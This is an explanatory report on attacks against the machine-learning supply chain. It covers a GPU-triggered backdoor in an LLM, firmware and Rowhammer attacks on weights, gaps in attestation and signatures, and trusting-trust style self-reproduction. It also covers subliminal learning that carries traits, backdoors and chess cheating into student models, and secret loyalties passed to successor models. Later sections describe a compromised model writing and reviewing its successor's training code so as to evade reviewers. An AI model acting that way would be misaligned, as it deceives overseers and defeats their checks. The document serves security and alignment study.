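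In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that needs no trigger phrase. They trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on one type of GPU and normal code on another, with the rounding differences between the two as the trigger. Everyone who used the model on the target hardware would be exposed, whatever they typed. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model produced vulnerable code 49.0 per cent of the time on the target, an A100, and 15.7 per cent on an H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. Before the researchers added the malicious behaviour, the rate was 11.8 per cent.

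The attacker would need to know the victim's set-up well. Loose and colleagues also processed one request at a time, whereas a busy server handles many together, which can change the order of the additions again. They did not show that the insecure code would still appear when requests are handled together.

Changing the arithmetic has had mixed results as a defence. In a simpler version of FloatDoor, where the model only emitted an invisible marker that identified the hardware, switching to 32-bit arithmetic cut the success rate from 100 per cent to below 1 per cent. Removing the smallest tenth of the weights had the same effect. But Möller and colleagues' backdoors worked well in 32-bit arithmetic because they were built for it. These defences seem to work because the attacker did not plan for them, and Loose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expected them might get around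 them.

When Wang and colleagues raised the precision, their trigger still worked 77.1 per cent of the time after optimisation, but it now usually worked before optimisation too, so the backdoor was no longer hidden in the unoptimised model. Further training on a small set of trusted examples worked better, reducing the trigger's success rate to 2 per cent or less for every model.

An auditor can also test the model in the exact form and on the exact hardware that its users will have. That would probably expose FloatDoor's insecure code, which appears without any trigger. DcL-BD and Wang and colleagues' attack also require a trigger, which the auditor would still have to come across.

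## What could accelerator firmware do, and who can check it?

A team that trusts its compiler still runs the compiled model on a chip whose firmware it cannot read. The firmware helps control which programs can use which parts of the chip's memory, and it can read and change that memory itself. On recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the firmware also produces the signed report that customers use to judge whether the chip is running the right firmware.

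### How a data-centre GPU starts

NVIDIA has published only an outline of this process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it for the H100, a data-centre GPU, from NVIDIA's patents and the messages that the open-source kernel driver exchanges with the chip.

The H100 starts its programs in a chain, checking NVIDIA's signature on each before running it. The chain begins with the chip's built-in security processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). On some boards a separate security chip, made by Microchip, also checks the FSP's firmware. The driver on the main computer then asks the FSP to start the GSP:

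1. The driver takes two programs from its own installation files and puts them in ordinary memory. One is a small first-stage program, and the other is the resource manager, which will run the GPU.
2. The driver tells the FSP where the first-stage program is and sends its hash, public key and signature.
3. The FSP copies the first-stage program, checks the signature and lets it run.
4. The first-stage program copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

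The driver delivers the firmware but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. Another processor, SEC2, handles encrypted data and wipes memory after use. Outsiders don't know exactly how the GSP and SEC2 start each other, because this happens inside the chip. They also aren't sure which processor reports on the GPU's firmware. A 2023 talk at NVIDIA's conference identified it as the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents identify it as SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since customers have to trust both processors anyway, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to inspect the reporting code.

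The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators maintain the server remotely. TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* (2025) explains that the BMC runs independently of the main processor and works even when the server is shut down. Gu and colleagues list the BMC among the routes an attacker could use to reach a GPU's settings.

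| Part | Can outsiders read its code? | What it can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | No | Checks the GSP's first-stage program and can refuse to run it |
| GSP | No | The GPU's memory and settings, and the main memory it shares with the driver |
| SEC2 | No | The GPU's protected memory, and probably the report on its firmware |
| Kernel driver | Yes, on Linux | The GPU's memory and the main computer's memory |
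| BMC | Depends on the server maker | Some GPU settings and, in an attacker's hands, the main operating system |

A GPU can read and write the main computer's memory without involving the main processor. A hardware filter called an IOMMU is meant to confine each device to the memory that the operating system has assigned to it. In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2016) loaded altered code onto one of the small processors inside an NVIDIA GPU. The code still did its original job, but it could also read and write any part of the main memory. They found a way around the IOMMU as Linux managed it at the time.

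The attack required brief control of the operating system's kernel. On an H100, the same attacker would also have to get past the signature checks. The experiment still gives a fair idea of what malicious firmware could do once running.

### Spoiling results

The easiest attack for malicious firmware would be to make a model useless, because changing a single number can be enough. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated this by attacking a GPU's memory chips rather than its firmware. These chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads some rows rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak in a neighbouring row until a bit there flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer.

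The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, which (apart from a few special values) represent

*weight* = ± 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *m* / 1024),

where *E* is a whole number stored in five bits and *m* is one stored in ten. For any weight smaller than 1, the top bit of *E* is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

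One such flip reduced the accuracy of the image model ResNet50 from 80.3 to 0.08 per cent. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would score 0.1 per cent. Four other models did just as badly. These were the worst results of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but on average eight attempts were enough to remove 99 per cent of a model's accuracy. Flips in *m* changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

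The researchers used an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, but it slows the GPU, and some cloud providers leave it off.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, have since defeated ECC on the same GPU. With ECC off, their method produced more than 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte. With ECC on, it caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the GPU unusable until it restarted. Three flips in one block could escape detection. When the GPU detected two flips, it took about ten milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data during that time. The researchers told NVIDIA in April 2026 and kept the attack secret until 25 August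 at NVIDIA's request.

These results apply to workstation GPUs. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory, and as of May 2026 nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with that kind of memory. But malicious firmware would not need Rowhammer, because the GSP can write to the GPU's memory directly. ECC would not catch the change, because it would treat the new value as correct data.

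### Stealing weights

Firmware that can write to the GPU's memory can also read the weights stored there. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained similar access from a program with no special rights. They used Rowhammer to change the program's page table, which maps the program's addresses to locations in GPU memory. That change let the program edit the table itself and so reach all of the GPU's memory.

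The researchers then copied a language model's weights and stole secret encryption keys from another program. They also changed one branch instruction (which decides what code runs next) in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix arithmetic, cutting models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were intact, so checking them would not have revealed the cause.

The researchers took control of the main computer even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory the GPU shares with its driver, and the driver treated the data there as trusted. Malicious GSP firmware would start with much of the access the researchers had to gain.

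Sending a model's weights out of the building is harder for firmware than reading them. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. The firmware would have to send this data through the main computer or directly to a network card, and NVIDIA's GPUs can use the direct route with some cards. Either way, a transfer of that size might show up in the network's traffic records. An encryption key is far smaller, so its transfer would be much easier to hide.

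### Planting a chosen behaviour

Planting a backdoor like ImpNet's from firmware would be harder still. An ML compiler has the model's graph, which identifies the input and output. Firmware has access only to blocks of memory and the programs that process them. It would have to find the block that held the user's request, check it for the trigger, and change the right numbers before the output left the chip. Models also vary in how they arrange their data, and large ones are spread across several GPUs.

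An attacker who knew exactly which model the victim would run could avoid much of this work. The GPUHammer paper cites earlier research that planted backdoors by flipping selected bits in a model's weights. If the weights were public, the attacker could calculate in advance which bits to flip. The firmware would then only have to recognise the weights and flip those bits.

Recognising known data in a GPU's memory is feasible. Zhu and colleagues located a particular GPU program by searching for its instructions, which took 3.1 seconds, and replaced its additions with subtractions while it ran. But a search for exact data fails when the data changes, as Thompson's search for a line of the login program would if that line were rewritten. The firmware would no longer find a model's weights if the publisher released an update or the victim stored them in a different number format. During training,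 the weights change at every step, so the firmware would have no fixed pattern to search for.

Library code such as cuBLAS is a better target for sabotage because it changes less often and is used by many models. But it is a poor place to plant a particular behaviour, because the same multiplication routine handles every layer and has no information about what the numbers represent. No one seems to have published a demonstration of firmware planting a chosen behaviour in a model.

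### What remote attestation proves

Malicious firmware might also avoid detection by misreporting what the GPU is running. Customers who rent a GPU can check its firmware and settings through remote attestation, in which the device sends a signed report of them. Remote attestation is part of confidential computing, which aims to protect a customer's data even from the server's owner. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is encrypted so that the server's own operating system cannot read it, and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU.

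According to Gu and colleagues, the process on an H100 works like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with hashes of some of its firmware to produce a second key, which it will use to sign reports. The original key signs a certificate for the second one.
3. The customer's checking software collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the last with its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a malicious driver cannot substitute a false one. It then verifies the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
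4. The GPU sends its report, which contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. The software checks the signature.
5. The software downloads NVIDIA's signed list of acceptable hashes and compares it with the report. If everything matches, the customer can allow the GPU to start work.

With NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the customer checks reports from the main processor and the GPU together. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after these checks succeed. Blackwell systems also encrypt data travelling between GPUs.

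A successful check proves that someone holding a key certified by NVIDIA signed a report containing hashes that NVIDIA accepts. If the key is still inside the chip and the code that made the measurements is sound, the GPU is running official firmware. The check is useful against a server owner who installs altered firmware.

Attestation does not prove that the official firmware is harmless. NVIDIA supplies the firmware, the keys and the list of acceptable hashes, so a backdoor in an official release would pass every check, whether it came from a dishonest employee, a corrupted compiler or a government order. Chip makers have been accused of adding backdoors under government orders.

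The report also doesn't cover everything that happens after the GPU starts. Gu and colleagues read roughly 4.2 million locations through which the main computer can access the H100's controls. With confidential computing on, the GPU hid the values of all but 1,042, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of those do. The researchers also found that the driver and GSP encrypt the content of their commands but not all the information about the queue, so a malicious server owner might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands that they can't read.

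### When the checks fail

Attestation and signed firmware are only as reliable as the devices that perform the checks. The customer's software for checking an H100 runs on the main processor, so an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine there can undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU itself.

EntrySign, a flaw that Google researchers found in AMD's processors, made such a break-in possible. These processors run microcode, low-level code that controls how they execute instructions, and are supposed to accept only microcode updates signed by AMD. According to a post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), the signature check used CMAC to calculate hashes. CMAC is designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key, and it is not a safe substitute for a hash function when an attacker knows the key.

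Rizzo, Janke and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, obtained the information they needed to defeat the check, so they could load their own microcode and change what the processor's instructions did. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161*, an attacker needs administrator rights on the server and could use the flaw to read or alter a confidential virtual machine. A cloud provider already has those rights, and confidential computing is meant to protect customers from anyone who has them.

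AMD has released fixes, but an operating-system update alone is not enough. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete repair needs new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Cloud customers have to rely on their provider to install it.

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers made public in October 2025, extracts the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. It uses a device, built from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000, that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, including fully updated ones. An attacker with such a key can forge the main processor's report. The researchers say this also compromises NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the attacker can run AI workloads without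 the protection the customer believes is in place.

The attacker must have physical access to the server, so an intruder working over the internet could not use the method. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its technology is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. This exclusion is a serious limitation for customers who want protection from the server's owner.

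Supermicro, a large server maker, has had repeated trouble with the check its BMCs perform before installing new firmware. It fixed one flaw in January 2025. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that his colleagues at the security company Binarly had found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. The fix for that second flaw was also incomplete, according to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) was his third article on the subject.

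An attacker could use these flaws to install firmware that remained after the BMC restarted and gave access to the main operating system. That September, the US agency CISA assessed the flaw that bypassed the January fix and listed no exploitation of it (GCVE, 2025). NVIDIA's own servers also have BMCs, and its *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced fixes for them in the same month.

Signatures also fail when someone steals the means of making them. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and stole about a terabyte of data. According to AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware*, this included source code for GPU drivers and firmware, so the thieves could read code that NVIDIA's customers cannot.

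The group also leaked two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and attackers soon used them to sign malware. The GPU would not have accepted altered firmware signed with these keys, and there is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys needed to sign firmware.

Attackers may not need to defeat a signature if they can exploit a flaw in genuine software. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14 such flaws in NVIDIA's drivers in May 2026, most of them serious. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another in the system firmware of the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI work, that could let an attacker with high privileges run code and tamper with data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA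 security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists versions before 1.110.13 as affected. Until their owners install the updates, such machines could pass a signature check and still be vulnerable.

### Has anyone found malicious GPU firmware?

Attackers have used malicious firmware in other devices. In February 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a group of hackers it called the Equation Group had malware that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives. Erasing the drive or reinstalling the operating system did not remove the malware, and it could create a hidden storage area that the operating system could not reach. Softpedia's *Firmware Of Over a Dozen Hard Drive Brands Altered to Lodge Malware* reports that a version from 2010 worked on six brands of drive and one from 2013 on twelve.

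Kaspersky explained that an infected drive was nearly impossible to check because the drive's own firmware handles any request to read or replace that firmware. Malicious firmware could respond to a read request with a clean copy, or report that an update had been installed when it had not. Kaspersky thought it easier to throw away a suspect drive than to clean it. But it found the disk malware on very few victims' machines and believed the group had used it only a few times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* puts the group's victims at about 500 systems in at least 42 countries and says that many people believe a state sponsored the group.

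The same method would not work on a GPU's GSP firmware, because the driver supplies a fresh copy whenever the GPU starts. To survive a reinstallation, malicious code would have to be stored somewhere more permanent, such as the on-board memory that holds the GPU's startup firmware. It would then have to pass the signature checks each time the GPU started.

No public report documents a malicious firmware implant in a GPU on a victim's machine. The best-known examples of GPU malware did not alter firmware. CIO's *New Linux rootkit leverages GPUs for stealth* describes Jellyfish, a demonstration program that hid in a GPU's memory and could read the main computer's memory. It ran through OpenCL, a standard way for ordinary programs to use a GPU. Malware that an anonymous seller later advertised also ran through OpenCL, according to HotHardware's *AMD And NVIDIA GPUs Are Shockingly Being Used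 To Secretly Store Sophisticated Malware*. The seller claimed to have tested it on several GPUs and found a buyer, but neither claim had been confirmed.

There may be no known cases because attackers have not needed GPU firmware, since driver flaws and stolen passwords are easier to use. It may also be that few people could recognise an implant if they had one. The Equation Group's disk malware went unreported for about five years after the date on its earliest known version. Kaspersky found it through the programs on victims' computers that rewrote the drives' firmware. A GPU implant would probably also need an installer on the main computer, which defenders are more likely to find than an implant in firmware they cannot read.

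## Can a compromise of machine-learning tools reproduce itself?

The backdoor in Thompson's compiler persisted because its victims used each version of the compiler to build the next. A compromise in a machine-learning tool could persist in the same way only if the tool helped make its own successor and the compromise survived that process. The table lists five candidates.

| Tool | Does it help make its successor? | Has anyone shown a compromise passing on? | What would stop it? |
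|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ compilers | Yes, they compile their own source | Yes, Thompson did with a C compiler | A compiler of separate descent |
| ML compilers | Not normally, since another compiler builds them | No | A clean copy |
| Firmware | It may control its own update, but the manufacturer builds the new version | Only as persistence on one device | Replacing the device or rewriting its memory from outside |
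| Models that write training code | Yes, in part | No | Review of the code |
| Models whose outputs train other models | Yes, where developers use them this way | Yes, for simple traits in the laboratory, with losses | Usually, a different base model |

### Compilers and firmware

The C and C++ compilers used to build machine-learning software also compile themselves, so a compromised one can reproduce itself just as Thompson described. GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, can build both PyTorch's C++ core and itself. Its standard build compiles GCC's source three times, using the newly built compiler for the second and third rounds, and then compares the last two results. This comparison catches many ordinary faults but would not detect a compromise like Thompson's.

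ML compilers such as TVM and XLA do not compile themselves, but they are written largely in C++, so an attacker could use a self-reproducing backdoor in the C++ compiler that builds them. The corrupted compiler could recognize TVM's source, as Thompson's compiler recognized the login program, and insert ImpNet's detector whenever someone built TVM from clean code. Installing a fresh copy of TVM would not help if its supplier had used the same corrupted compiler. Thompson's attack and ImpNet have each worked, but nobody seems to have combined them.

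Compromised firmware is less able to reproduce itself. An implant that fakes firmware updates, as hard-drive malware can, only keeps the old, compromised version on one device. The manufacturer builds the new version elsewhere, and a replacement drive comes without the implant.

### The recognition problem

Even a true loop breaks if the compromised tool fails to recognise its successor. Thompson's code matched fixed lines of text, and so does the modern Go version in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*. To reproduce, the Go version looks for the exact opening of the `Parse` function and for one line inside it, `p.init(base, src, errh, pragh, mode)`. Renaming one item in that line would stop it from reproducing, and the attacker would find out only by testing the next compiler.

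The attack ends if the compromised compiler fails to recognise the compiler's source code, whereas failing to recognise the login program loses the attacker only one backdoor. If a pattern has an independent probability *p* of surviving each release, its chance of surviving *n* releases is *p*ⁿ. With an invented figure of 95 per cent per release, the chance of surviving twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

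An attacker could match the code's structure instead of its text, which would still work if names changed but not if the code were thoroughly rewritten. ImpNet avoids this problem by altering every model it compiles. That is enough to plant a backdoor, but a self-reproducing tool has to recognize its own next version among everything it processes.

### Models that write the next model's code

A language model can read a program that is new to it and describe what it does, so rewriting the program may not defeat an attack that uses one. Language models also now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure covers the whole codebase,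 not just the code that trains models.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90 per cent of its own code. The tool is helping to build its successor, but it is a program wrapped around a model, and changing the program does not change the model's weights. To reproduce itself, a compromise in the weights would have to reach the code or data used to train a later model.

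Malicious training code would also be visible in the source, so it would not be a trusting-trust attack in the strict sense unless the model changed something outside the repository, such as the settings of a training run.

Code written by a compromised model might get little human review. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Those bugs were in code written by engineers, so the estimate is a poor guide to how often the reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage. If the same compromised model wrote and reviewed the code, the review would be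 no more independent than a compiler's check of its own output.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also influence its successor through training data, because developers often train one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on traits it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

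1. Give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
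5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student whose teacher had no such instruction.

Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Their main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through a training service that is no longer available, so van der Weijden and colleagues worked with open models. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral8B. The largest changes came when they replaced animals with politicians. About 78 per cent of a Qwen student's answers named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06 per cent of the control's. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, for example when it was the elephant, dog or tiger.

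Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start from identical weights, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the grid of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on each output in the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. In the simplest case, one small training step towards those outputs moves the student's weights by

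*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where *η* is the step size and *J*ᵀ is *J* with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying *d* and *s* weight by weight and adding the results shows whether the two moves point the same way:

*d* · *s* = *η* |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. The result covers only one small step and does not establish how much of the trait will pass to the student. It also depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point, because the same change to the weights would have a different effect in a different model.

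### Does the trait survive a change of base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and most later tests have also found no transfer when teacher and student start from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo and found no transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on the answers raised another Qwen model's counting accuracy from 27.3 to as much as 59.8 per cent. A Nemotron model reached 9.5 per cent, no better than before, though it could learn the task when taught directly.

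Traits can sometimes pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student did so in 57 to 80 per cent. The same paper cites earlier work in which ordinary language carried traits between model families more readily than numbers did.

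Ordinary language is also closer to what developers train on. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases of existing text. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The experiment paired copies of the same model.

### Backdoors and the limits of the effect

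A self-reproducing attack needs behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, unlike a general preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested a backdoor. They trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, which they did 95.5 per cent of the time, and then had them write number sequences. Student models trained on those sequences answered in French 23.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, with individual students ranging from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent. They never did so when it contained a man's name.

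Those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. With the written numbers alone, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17.0 per cent and fell to 8.5 per cent by the end of training.

The same researchers trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that cheated at chess by tampering with the game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

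Training a student model only on its own writing does not necessarily remove the risk. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student wrote invented words or numbers and a second model, the judge, scored them. The judge's favourite animal measurably influenced the student in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 per cent, and the animals the students named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

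*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises the strongest doubts about the effect's importance. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. A Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers at rank 32 but 22.0 per cent at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When the researchers trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's standard prompt and tested it without one, the rate fell to 12.9 per cent, not far above the original model's 8.9.

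Many developers use LoRA to adapt existing models, but training a new model from scratch changes all the weights. On this evidence, a subliminal trait is more likely to spread among adapted copies of one model than from one newly trained model to the next.

### Ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested this loop over ten generations. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that the owl-preferring model wrote. Each copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy. The owl-preferring model mentioned owls in every answer, the first copy in 55.6 per cent of answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. After the first copy, each generation mentioned owls about 90 per cent as often as the one before, on average.

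When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal signals were still shifted towards those of the teacher models that favoured owls. Adding that shift to an untouched model, also without the prompt, made it mention owls in 18.9 per cent of answers. A model can therefore retain a trait that doesn't appear in its answers.

These results come from favourable conditions. Every generation started from the same base model, and the researchers chose two of the three lines because their teachers' answers mostly passed the number filter. Another teacher answered mainly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its answers and the trait died out. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would eventually vanish in the lines that kept it. Thompson's backdoor, by contrast, did not weaken from one generation to the next.

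### Recognising a target by its meaning

Subliminal learning is passive, in that the teacher's trait passes on without the teacher doing anything to help. A compromised model might instead act on purpose when it works on its successor. The argument that this would solve Thompson's recognition problem has five premises:

1. A model writes much of the code or data that trains its successor.
2. It can recognise training code by what the code does, even after a rewrite.
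3. Someone can give it a hidden disposition to act when it recognises that code.
4. Its changes give the successor the same disposition, including the tendency to pass it on.
5. The developer's checks miss the changes in every generation.

Anthropic's figures support the claim about authorship, at least for code in general. There is also good evidence that models can recognise training code. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks, which no list of fixed text patterns could produce. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

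Researchers have also hidden conditional behaviour in language models, as FloatDoor did with insecure code, but they chose simple conditions, such as a type of GPU or a woman's name. It is harder to make a behaviour trigger reliably when the model is editing the program that will train its successor, and no experiment described here attempted this.

The attack is most likely to fail at passing the disposition on to the next model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that a little malicious code in the loss function can plant a backdoor, but people wrote that code, and the resulting model could not write it again. A self-reproducing version would have to teach the successor to recognise the next training program and make an equivalent change there, whereas Thompson's compiler only had to copy its own text. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the full cycle, even on a small model.

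Reviewers can read malicious training code, so an attacker who used it would have to deceive them, but the code could work on any model it trains. A subliminal signal in data gives reviewers almost nothing to find, but it usually fails if the developer switches to a different base model.

The trait's gradual loss is also less certain to be an obstacle here than in the owl experiment, because a model that deliberately retrained its successor might restore the trait to full strength each time. It might equally make a mistake that exposed the whole line of models, as the compiler's growth exposed the attack at PWB, but both possibilities are conjecture.

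*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the further objection that a corrupted compiler could also corrupt the programs people use to inspect binaries. Its author doubts that an AI system could, in the foreseeable future, hide its own weights from a defender by corrupting inspection tools. This is only limited reassurance, because the post also argues that nobody can yet fully work out what a network's weights do.

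### Inherited secret loyalties

In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the research organisation Forethought considered how AI models could inherit secret loyalties. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular person or group while concealing that it does so. Someone with enough access to an AI company, such as a senior executive, might build a secret loyalty into a model that helps develop later ones. That model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems that governments or armed forces come to rely on.

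A model's loyalty to a principal would be more adaptable than Thompson's secret password, which worked in only one program, because the model could look for any opportunity to serve that principal. This adaptability would also make the loyalty harder to copy into a successor. A successor that kept only a vague preference for the principal might be useless to the attacker, and one that showed the preference too openly would reveal the attack.

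The evidence for inheritance is indirect. Dubiński and colleagues cite secret loyalties as one of the concerns behind their work, but they tested backdoors, skills and cheating at chess instead because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably. Their French-speaking student models show that a conditional behaviour can partly pass between copies of one base model. There seems to be no published experiment in which a model passed a secret loyalty to its successor, through data or by writing the successor's training code.

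## What do a matching hash, a valid signature and a code review prove?

A compromised tool, whether or not it can copy itself into its successor, has to pass the checks people make on software they download. They compare its hash, verify its signature, look up how it was built, or rely on someone else having read the source. These checks are useful, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

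### What each check establishes

As before, *C*(*s*, *b*) is the file that build tool *b* produces from source *s*. The user downloads a file *x* and wants to know that *x* = *C*(*s*, *g*), where *g* is a good build tool and *s* is harmless. A matching hash, a valid signature and a code review do not establish this.

| Check | What a successful result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
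| Hash | *x* is identical to the file from which someone calculated the reference hash | Whether that file was harmless |
| Signature | Someone able to use a particular key approved *x* | Whether that person was the key's owner, and whether the owner had examined *x* |
| Provenance attestation | A build service reported that it made *x* from a named source by a named process | Whether the source was the right one, and whether the build tools were sound |
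| Code review | Somebody read *s* and did not object | Whether *x* came from *s*, and whether the reader missed anything |

Thompson's compiler could pass all four checks. Even an attestation that the supplier built the evil binary *e* from the clean source *s* would be true, because compiling *s* with *e* produces *e*, or *e* = *C*(*s*, *e*).

A hash check also depends on where the reference hash comes from. Pip compares each download with the hash that PyPI lists, but PyPI calculates that hash from whatever the publisher uploaded, so the comparison detects damaged downloads but not malicious uploads. A hash that a team recorded earlier in a lock file is more useful because pip rejects any file that doesn't match it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends lock files and points out that `pip freeze`, a common way to record dependencies, saves only names and version numbers. Even a lock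 file with hashes will pin the malicious version if a team creates it during an attack.

The main framework for provenance attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its first level, the publisher only has to supply a record of the build. At the second, a hosted build service must sign the record. At the third, the service must also keep builds from influencing one another and keep its signing key away from build steps the project wrote.

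PyPI supports attestations for projects that use Trusted Publishers, which let a named build job upload the package with a short-lived token. With these attestations, users can detect a release that did not come from the project's usual build job.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a similar scheme for models. One signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, so a user can tell if anyone has replaced the weights since the publisher signed them. But if a tampered loss function put a backdoor in the weights during training, the publisher would sign the backdoored weights, and the signature would still be valid.

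### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Machines that run it often hold keys for several AI services, which makes the library an attractive target for thieves. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October.

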